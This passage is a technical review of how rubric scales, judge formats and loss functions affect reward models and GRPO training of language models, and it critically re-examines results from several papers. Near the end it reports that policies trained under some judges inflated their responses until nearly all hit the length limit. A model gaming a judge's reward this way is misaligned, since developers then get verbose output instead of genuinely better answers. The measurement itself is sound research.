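The symmetric thresholds score highest in 7 of the 12 rows and have the highest average, 1.8 points above the scaled loss. More than half of that lead comes from one model, Llama trained on HelpSteer2. The scaled loss scores only slightly higher than the margin loss here, although it scored 1.2 points higher when Wang and colleagues trained on preferences alone.

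Afsharrad and colleagues trained each model with a single random seed, and some of the differences look like luck. Zephyr-7B is a version of Mistral-7B, yet with soft labels on HelpSteer2 the two score 80.7% and 69.4% on RewardBench. The asymmetric version does worse than the symmetric one in 10 of 12 rows, by as much as 7.9 points. They take this as a sign that people's preferences are symmetric. But the asymmetric version can also learn symmetric thresholds, and it adds only three parameters to a model with billions, so I suspect unstable training explains much of the gap.

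### Does the exact strength matter?

The best evidence on this comes from an experiment in which Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved some labels up or down one level before training the symmetric version on HelpSteer2. A one-level move can turn "slightly better" into 0 but never reverses a preference, so it mostly damages the information about strength.

| Share of labels changed | Moved one level: RewardBench | Replaced at random: RewardBench |
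|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every label by one level did not change accuracy, while replacing every label at random reduced it to about chance. The direction of a preference therefore matters far more than its exact strength for getting the order right. Afsharrad and colleagues call the one-level moves "systematic", but each label was equally likely to move up or down. A judge that always overstates its preferences would make a different kind of error. Learned thresholds should be able to correct for that too by moving outwards, but the experiment didn't test this.

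Strength might still affect how large the rewards are, which neither benchmark measures. On RewardBench, a plain Bradley-Terry model ranked 433 pairs wrongly and the symmetric version 282. When the plain model was wrong, its rewards favoured the worse response by 3.83 on average, compared with 0.50 for the symmetric version. Afsharrad and colleagues see this 87% drop as a sign of better calibration, but the penalty on thresholds also keeps all of the symmetric version's rewards small. A fair comparison would divide each model's average error size by its typical reward gap, though the number of errors can be compared directly because it doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.

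They also tested how well the reward gap predicts the label. On 448 held-out pairs, the symmetric version got 29.7% of labels exactly right and 72.5% within one level. For comparison, they fitted thresholds to the reward gaps of models already trained with the older losses. The best of these got 16.1% exactly right and 48.7% within one level.

Those baselines are suspiciously weak. Always guessing 0 would be exactly right for 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs and within one level for 55%, based on the average labels reported by Wang and colleagues. Afsharrad and colleagues fitted the thresholds to the same pairs that had trained the rewards. Reward gaps tend to be wider on pairs used in training, so thresholds fitted to them would be too far apart for new pairs. Fitting the thresholds to new pairs would better test whether they have to be learned during training.

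Raters couldn't choose the 0 label, which appears when their preferences roughly cancel out, for example when two call one response slightly better and the third prefers the other. Wang and colleagues excluded these pairs. Afsharrad and colleagues seem to have kept them, since their 9,125 training and test pairs match the size of the dataset before the exclusion. The ordinal loss treats a 0 as evidence that the two responses are about equally good, but a 0 could also mean that raters disagreed about what makes a response good.

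### When a judge supplies the labels

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, provide the nearest thing to a test of a judge's scale. They collected four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts, from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 grade them in two ways:

- **Aspect ratings.** GPT-4 saw all four responses together and rated each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a reason for each rating. The prompts described every level. For instruction-following, a 2 was "Addresses one aspect poorly" and a 4 was "Near alignment, minor deviations".
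- **Overall score.** GPT-4 saw one response, wrote advice on how to improve it, and gave it a score from 1 to 10. The prompt described only the two ends, as worst and best.

Cui and colleagues averaged the four aspect ratings and turned both kinds of score into preference pairs. They then used a margin loss to train a reward model on each set. The table shows how often the reward models agreed with human preferences.

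| Human preference data | Aspect ratings | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 65.2% | 62.0% |
| OpenAI Summarization | 74.0% | 73.0% |
| Stanford SHP | 73.7% | 73.6% |
| Average | 71.0% | 69.9% |

Most of the difference comes from WebGPT, the most informative row. Both training sets included human preferences from the other three sources, and only 45% of the training pairs came from UltraFeedback, so the two models shared much of their training data.

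The described levels may have helped, but the two methods differed in too many other ways to tell. Cui and colleagues suggest that rating the aspects separately was more precise, or that seeing all four responses together kept GPT-4's standards consistent. A simpler possibility is that the aspect ratings could separate more pairs, because the average of four ratings from 1 to 5 can take 17 values and the overall score only 10.

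The overall scores may also have been faulty. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, found a strong mismatch between the overall scores in the published dataset and the quality of the responses they favoured. dvilasuero, who edited the notes for Argilla's Notus model, reported that using the aspect ratings instead changed the preferred response in about half of cases. Notus, trained on the resulting preference pairs, beat the earlier Zephyr model on AlpacaEval. The notes do not show which kind of score would work better once the faulty ones are corrected. If the reward model for overall scores was trained on the same faulty data, its lower accuracy is weak evidence about the scale.

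Averaging the aspects also hides which principle a response broke. UltraFeedback's honesty rating covers whether a response expresses uncertainty, so it is close to the principle about guessing. A response rated 2 for honesty and 5 for everything else averages 4.25. One rated 5 for honesty and 4, 4 and 3 for the rest averages 4.0, so the less honest response is preferred. *Helpful or Safe?* makes a similar point about responses where helpfulness and safety conflict, since a single label can only reflect one of them.

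No published experiment seems to have changed only a judge's scale, or only the wording of its levels, and then trained reward models on the results. Kim and colleagues varied the range of numbers, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied the prompt and the scale, but neither study trained reward models on the judge's scores. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares true-or-false verdicts with scores from 0 to 10, but uses them directly as rewards, without training a reward model on them.

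Such an experiment would need more training runs than these studies used. In the test with labels moved by one level, the five RewardBench scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and no clear trend, which gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. With that much variation, a researcher would need about 35 runs per rubric for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point, the size of the average gap in UltraFeedback. For a difference of 3 points, about four runs per rubric would be enough.

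## Rubric scores as the reward in reinforcement learning

A developer can also skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the judge's scores, as OpenAI did in part with its rule-based rewards. Many newer systems do this but compare each score only with the scores of other responses to the same prompt, so different features of the rating scale matter.

### Scores relative to a group

The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, often eight or sixteen, and the judge scores each of them. In the version that *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) uses for rubric rewards, a response with reward $R_i$ gets the advantage

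$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If all eight responses score 4, the mean is 4, every difference from it is zero, and none of the responses gets a learning signal. The result is the same if they all score 1 or all score 5. The spread is also zero in these cases, so the software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

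Suppose the judge's expected score is 4.02 for one response and 4.00 for the other seven. The mean is 4.0025 and the standard deviation is 0.0066, so the first response gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. A group with one score of 5 and seven scores of 1 has the same advantages. Even if the 0.02 difference is noise, training gives it as much weight as the difference between following a principle and breaking it.

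*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) compares the true gaps between responses with the judge's random error. If that error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, a response whose true score is 0.2 above the average of its group of eight gets a positive advantage about 98% of the time, compared with about 58% for a response whose true score is 0.02 above.

Rewards of 0 or 1 avoid most of this problem. In a group of eight with at least one 0 and one 1, the standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) contrasts this with a recommendation system whose rewards were averages of up to 40 votes, where in the worst case a single vote could have as much effect as all 40. One training run with such rewards became unstable after about 850 steps, while another model, which had a control on length, trained normally.

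A developer can skip dividing by the group's spread, or divide by the spread of a whole batch instead. *AlphaBet* (2026) tested the first option on a model that forecasts events. Dividing by the group's spread made the model's probabilities too extreme, without significantly changing how often its top answer was right. The rewards came from a formula for scoring forecasts, not from a judge, so the size of the effect may differ for rubric scores.

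Comparing scores within a group also removes some problems. The advantages stay the same if a judge adds one point to every score, or if the developer converts a 1–5 scale linearly to 0–100. Multiplying the levels by 10, which made a large difference for Mu and colleagues, would have no effect here if the judge's score were the only reward. A lenient judge still does harm when it gives good and mediocre responses the same top score.

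Normalizing scores within a group also removes the pass mark. If one response scores 2 and seven score 1, the 2 gets an advantage of 2.65, even if every score below 4 means a violation. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 18% of the responses in one early training batch had failed but still had a positive advantage. They propose subtracting the group's mean or a fixed pass mark, whichever is higher. With a pass mark of 4, the 2 gets an advantage of −2 and each 1 gets −3. A group of eight 1s now provides a training signal as well, though a group of eight 4s still doesn't.

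Garg and colleagues tried this on models that learn to check answers to coding and mathematics problems. Average accuracy fell by about 1.5 percentage points on the kind of problem used in training. It rose by 1.5 points on mathematics after training on code, and by 0.2 points on code after training on mathematics.

### An overall rating or a list of criteria

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared several ways of producing the judge's score. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, about 20,000 science prompts, with 16 responses to each prompt. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. For each prompt, a language model had used a reference answer to write between 7 and 20 criteria, each labelled "Essential", "Important", "Optional" or "Pitfall". The main methods were:

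- **Direct rating.** The judge sees the prompt and response and gives a whole number from 1 to 10.
- **Reference rating.** The judge also sees the reference answer, and uses the same scale.
- **Criteria with an overall rating.** The judge sees all the criteria and gives one number from 1 to 10.
- **Criteria with a formula.** The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a formula adds up the results.

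The formula is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weights $w_j$ are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which count as met when the response avoids them.

For the question about extinct megafauna, a short list might contain one criterion of each type: the figure is in the right range (essential), the response marks it as an estimate (important), it explains why counts differ (optional), and it avoids unsupported exact figures (pitfall). A flat answer of "127 species" scores 1.0 out of 2.9, or 0.34, while "Perhaps 100 to 150 species" scores 2.6, or 0.90. These four yes-or-no criteria allow 14 different rewards, so a list of binary criteria can be a finer scale than an overall rating from 1 to 10.

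Gunjal and colleagues tested the medical models on HealthBench, whose criteria come from doctors, and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Across both tests, using criteria with an overall rating worked best. It produced relative improvements over direct rating of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, but its lead over reference rating was small.

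A smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, helps separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of the reference answer.

| What the judge saw besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written criteria, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written criteria, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
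| Criteria written by people | 34.8% |

Every judge in this table gave a whole number from 1 to 10, so the scale can't explain the differences. The judges differed in how much information they were given about a good answer to the particular prompt. A variant that used the same four yes-or-no criteria for every prompt did poorly, which also suggests that the content of the criteria mattered more than the format.

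Only the comparison between the overall rating and the formula changes the scale while keeping the criteria. Even there, the judge sees the criteria together and decides how much each one counts when giving an overall rating, while the formula uses hand-picked weights and the judge sees each criterion separately. The better results for the overall rating could come from any of these differences.

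HealthBench probably favours the methods that use criteria, because it grades with similar checklists. GPT-4o-mini also supplied both the rewards and the HealthBench grades. GPQA-Diamond has neither problem, and the gain there was smaller. Small differences between HealthBench scores mean little, since what appears to be the same configuration scores 35.9% in one of the paper's experiments and 37.2% in another.

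When Gunjal and colleagues repeated the medical training with different judges, the benefit of adding criteria varied widely. The policy's score rose from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge and from 25.3% to 27.9% with GPT-4o-mini, but only from 24.9% to 25.0% with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge.

### Adding up points or choosing a level

In an earlier project, *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed how much the layout of a five-point rubric can matter to a weak judge. They had Llama 2 70B write four responses to each prompt and score each one three times. They used the responses with the highest and lowest average scores as a preference pair for direct preference optimisation, and discarded the pair if the scores were equal.

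Yuan and colleagues first tried a prompt that described five levels and had the model choose one. They then wrote an additive prompt, which had the model give one point for a relevant response, another for covering much of the question, and further points for usefulness, good organisation and expert quality. They compared the two prompts on responses that people had ranked, using a version of the model that had not been trained as a judge.

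| | Choose one of five levels | Add up to five points |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same order as people's ranking | 26.6% | 65.1% |
| Whole ranking identical to people's | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| Spearman correlation | −0.18 | 0.25 |

Yuan and colleagues think the model had difficulty breaking a multiple-choice decision into smaller judgments. Ties may account for part of the 26.6%, but the negative correlation means the model tended to give worse responses higher scores.

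The prompts also differed in what they penalised. The multiple-choice prompt put a response on level 1 if it repeated the question in its first sentence or drew on personal experience, and it described level 3 as helpful but not written by an AI assistant. The additive prompt gave the third point whether or not the response seemed to come from an AI. Human-written test responses could easily have scored lower under the multiple-choice prompt for reasons unrelated to quality, so the large gap is only partly evidence for additive scoring. Yuan and colleagues also didn't train a policy with the multiple-choice prompt.

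Their project also shows how repeated scores can limit training. Without training on examples of good judging, the model sometimes failed to give a score in the right format, and most of its scores were 4. It produced only 541 usable pairs in the first round, compared with 3,964 when it was first trained on 1,630 judging examples. The policy trained on the smaller set of pairs improved much less.

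### True-or-false verdicts against scores from 0 to 10

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* comes closest to isolating the effect of scale format. Its judges assessed each criterion separately, using either true/false labels or scores from 0 to 10, while the criteria, weights and training settings stayed the same. The experiment trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, with two judges on medicine and science. GPT-OSS-120B graded the results on four test sets.

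Scores from 0 to 10 produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. The advantage came mainly with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, where these scores did better in seven of eight comparisons, by an average of 1.1 percentage points. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, they did better in only three of eight, and the average gain was about a third of a point. In a further test with a 7-billion-parameter policy and judge, the longer scale did better on three of four test sets, but the test compared only the best checkpoint from each run.

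This is probably because finer scores separate more responses. The 0–10 scale reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. With true-or-false verdicts, 26% to 38% of pairs were tied, but only 3% to 8% of groups had eight identical rewards, because each reward combined several verdicts.

Finer scores weren't consistently more accurate. With GPT-OSS-20B, agreement with three stronger models was lower on the 0–10 scale than for true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, even though the policies trained with the 0–10 scale were usually better. But the two accuracy figures aren't fully comparable, because near misses on the 0–10 scale earn partial credit and wrong true-or-false verdicts earn none.

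Another part of the same experiment suggests that ties do not always matter. When GPT-OSS-20B gave true-or-false verdicts without an explanation, 69% of the pairs from Qwen3-1.7B tied on medical prompts, and all rewards were identical in 39% of groups. When it explained first, the figures were 35% and 6%. The two trained policies scored almost the same on HealthBench, at 0.262 and 0.261. The tie rates cover only the first 80 training steps of one run, so the gap may have narrowed later. Still, the policy trained on verdicts without explanations seems to have learned enough from the groups whose rewards varied.

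The order of the judge's output had a more consistent effect than the scale. Giving the verdict before the explanation produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, especially with the smaller judge. Writing the explanation first may lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict.

### When the scores stop differing

Scores tend to bunch together as a policy improves because more responses reach the top of the scale. *PAPO* (2026) measured this with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The share of responses with no learning signal rose from about 40% to 69% during training.

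A criterion can stop affecting training even when the total reward still varies. If all responses in a group meet the criterion, or all fail it, its contribution is the same for each response and cancels out when they are compared. *RuACT* (2026) measured how often this happened while training Qwen3-4B on the medical prompts from *Rubrics as Rewards*. All the responses met the criterion in 35.7% of cases and none did in 25.2%, so in about three-fifths of cases the criterion had no effect on which responses in a group the training favoured. Increasing its weight wouldn't help, because every response would still get the same score on it.

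A strict pass-or-fail rule can remove nearly all the reward signal. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), only 21 of 6,000 responses earned any reward when a perfect rubric score was required, and a response that scored 0.92 got zero. With partial credit, 62.2% of responses earned a reward.

A middle level doesn't guarantee useful variation either. *QUEST* (2026), a system for training research agents, first scored each criterion 0 ("not satisfied"), 0.5 ("partially satisfied") or 1 ("satisfied"), and about half the scores were close to 1. It then used the same three numbers for a loss, tie or win against a stronger model's report. The policy lost nearly every comparison early in training, so the scores collapsed towards 0. *QUEST* abandoned both versions, which failed because the policy's responses clustered at one end of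 the scale.

A judge can pass an accuracy test and still have this problem. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with probes that read the activations of small models. The probe on an 8-billion-parameter model was accurate on a fixed test set, but late in training it gave nearly constant rewards within all eight groups that the researchers inspected. Rewards from a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model varied more, and that probe produced the best policy. Eight groups of four responses are a small sample, but collecting the same figures during training takes almost no extra work.

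Most variation in rubric scores comes from differences between prompts, and GRPO discards that variation. In one analysis in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), differences between responses to the same prompt accounted for only 15.7% of the variation in rubric points on medical prompts and 17.6% on science prompts. As in the three-scale experiment, high agreement on a mixed test set can hide weak agreement on similar items, so developers who plan to use the scores as rewards should measure agreement separately for each prompt.

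### Expected scores as rewards

Using the expected score instead of a whole number breaks ties, but also creates the tiny differences that group normalisation magnifies. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of score with two judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini. Their method averages the judges' expected scores, giving more weight to the judge whose probabilities are less spread out. It also filters out the learning signal from responses on which the judges strongly disagree.

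With the filter on, replacing whole-number scores with weighted expected scores raised the policy's HealthBench score from 0.295 to 0.364. Without the filter, the policy trained on expected scores reached only 0.330, slightly below the 0.338 and 0.339 reached by policies trained on rewards from each of the two judges alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that unreliable scores on disputed responses distort the advantages of the whole group.

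The change from 0.295 to 0.364 also involved a shorter scale. The whole-number judges used ten levels, while the expected scores used five so that each score would be a single token. The experiment can't separate the effects of using expected scores, shortening the scale and weighting the judges by confidence.

Chance may also explain some of the gain. In a test of the filter with another pair of judges, removing 2% of responses lowered the score from 0.314 to 0.273, while removing 5% raised it to 0.330. Such a small difference in filtering seems unlikely to change the score that much unless training runs vary by several points. Liu and colleagues report five runs per method only for GPQA-Diamond, where their method's lead over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

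The choice of judge affected the results in these experiments even when the rubric was fixed. Models trained with five different judges scored from 0.296 to 0.339 on HealthBench, up from 0.257 before training. Training with some judges also led to very long responses. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share of responses that reached the 4,000-character limit rose from 4% before training to 97% after. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, adding a length penalty halved the average response length and raised the HealthBench score from 0.296 to 0.314. A rubric that doesn't mention length may therefore need a separate length penalty.

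### Rubric wording and the trained policy

Most of these experiments change what the judge knows or how it reports a score, and few change only the rubric's wording and then train a policy. Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels "Essential", "Important", "Optional" and "Pitfall" but kept the criteria, and the HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. The labels therefore produced no clear gain, though given the variation between runs, the result isn't evidence that they do harm. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

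*When Rubrics Backfire* found that rubric edits can preserve a judge's benchmark agreement but still shift its preference labels and the policies trained on them.

Changing the rubric can also help, particularly once the policy has learned to satisfy the original. *RARE* (2026) tested this on three types of video task. When the system first revised a shared rubric, the researchers split training into two branches that started from the same model and used the same order of data. One branch kept the old rubric and the other used the new one. The branch with the new rubric was ahead by an average of 0.12 points after five steps and 0.79 after 20, and it finished ahead on all three types. The revision drew on problems in the policy's recent responses, so the gain came from new content in the rubric, not just from clearer wording of the same criteria.
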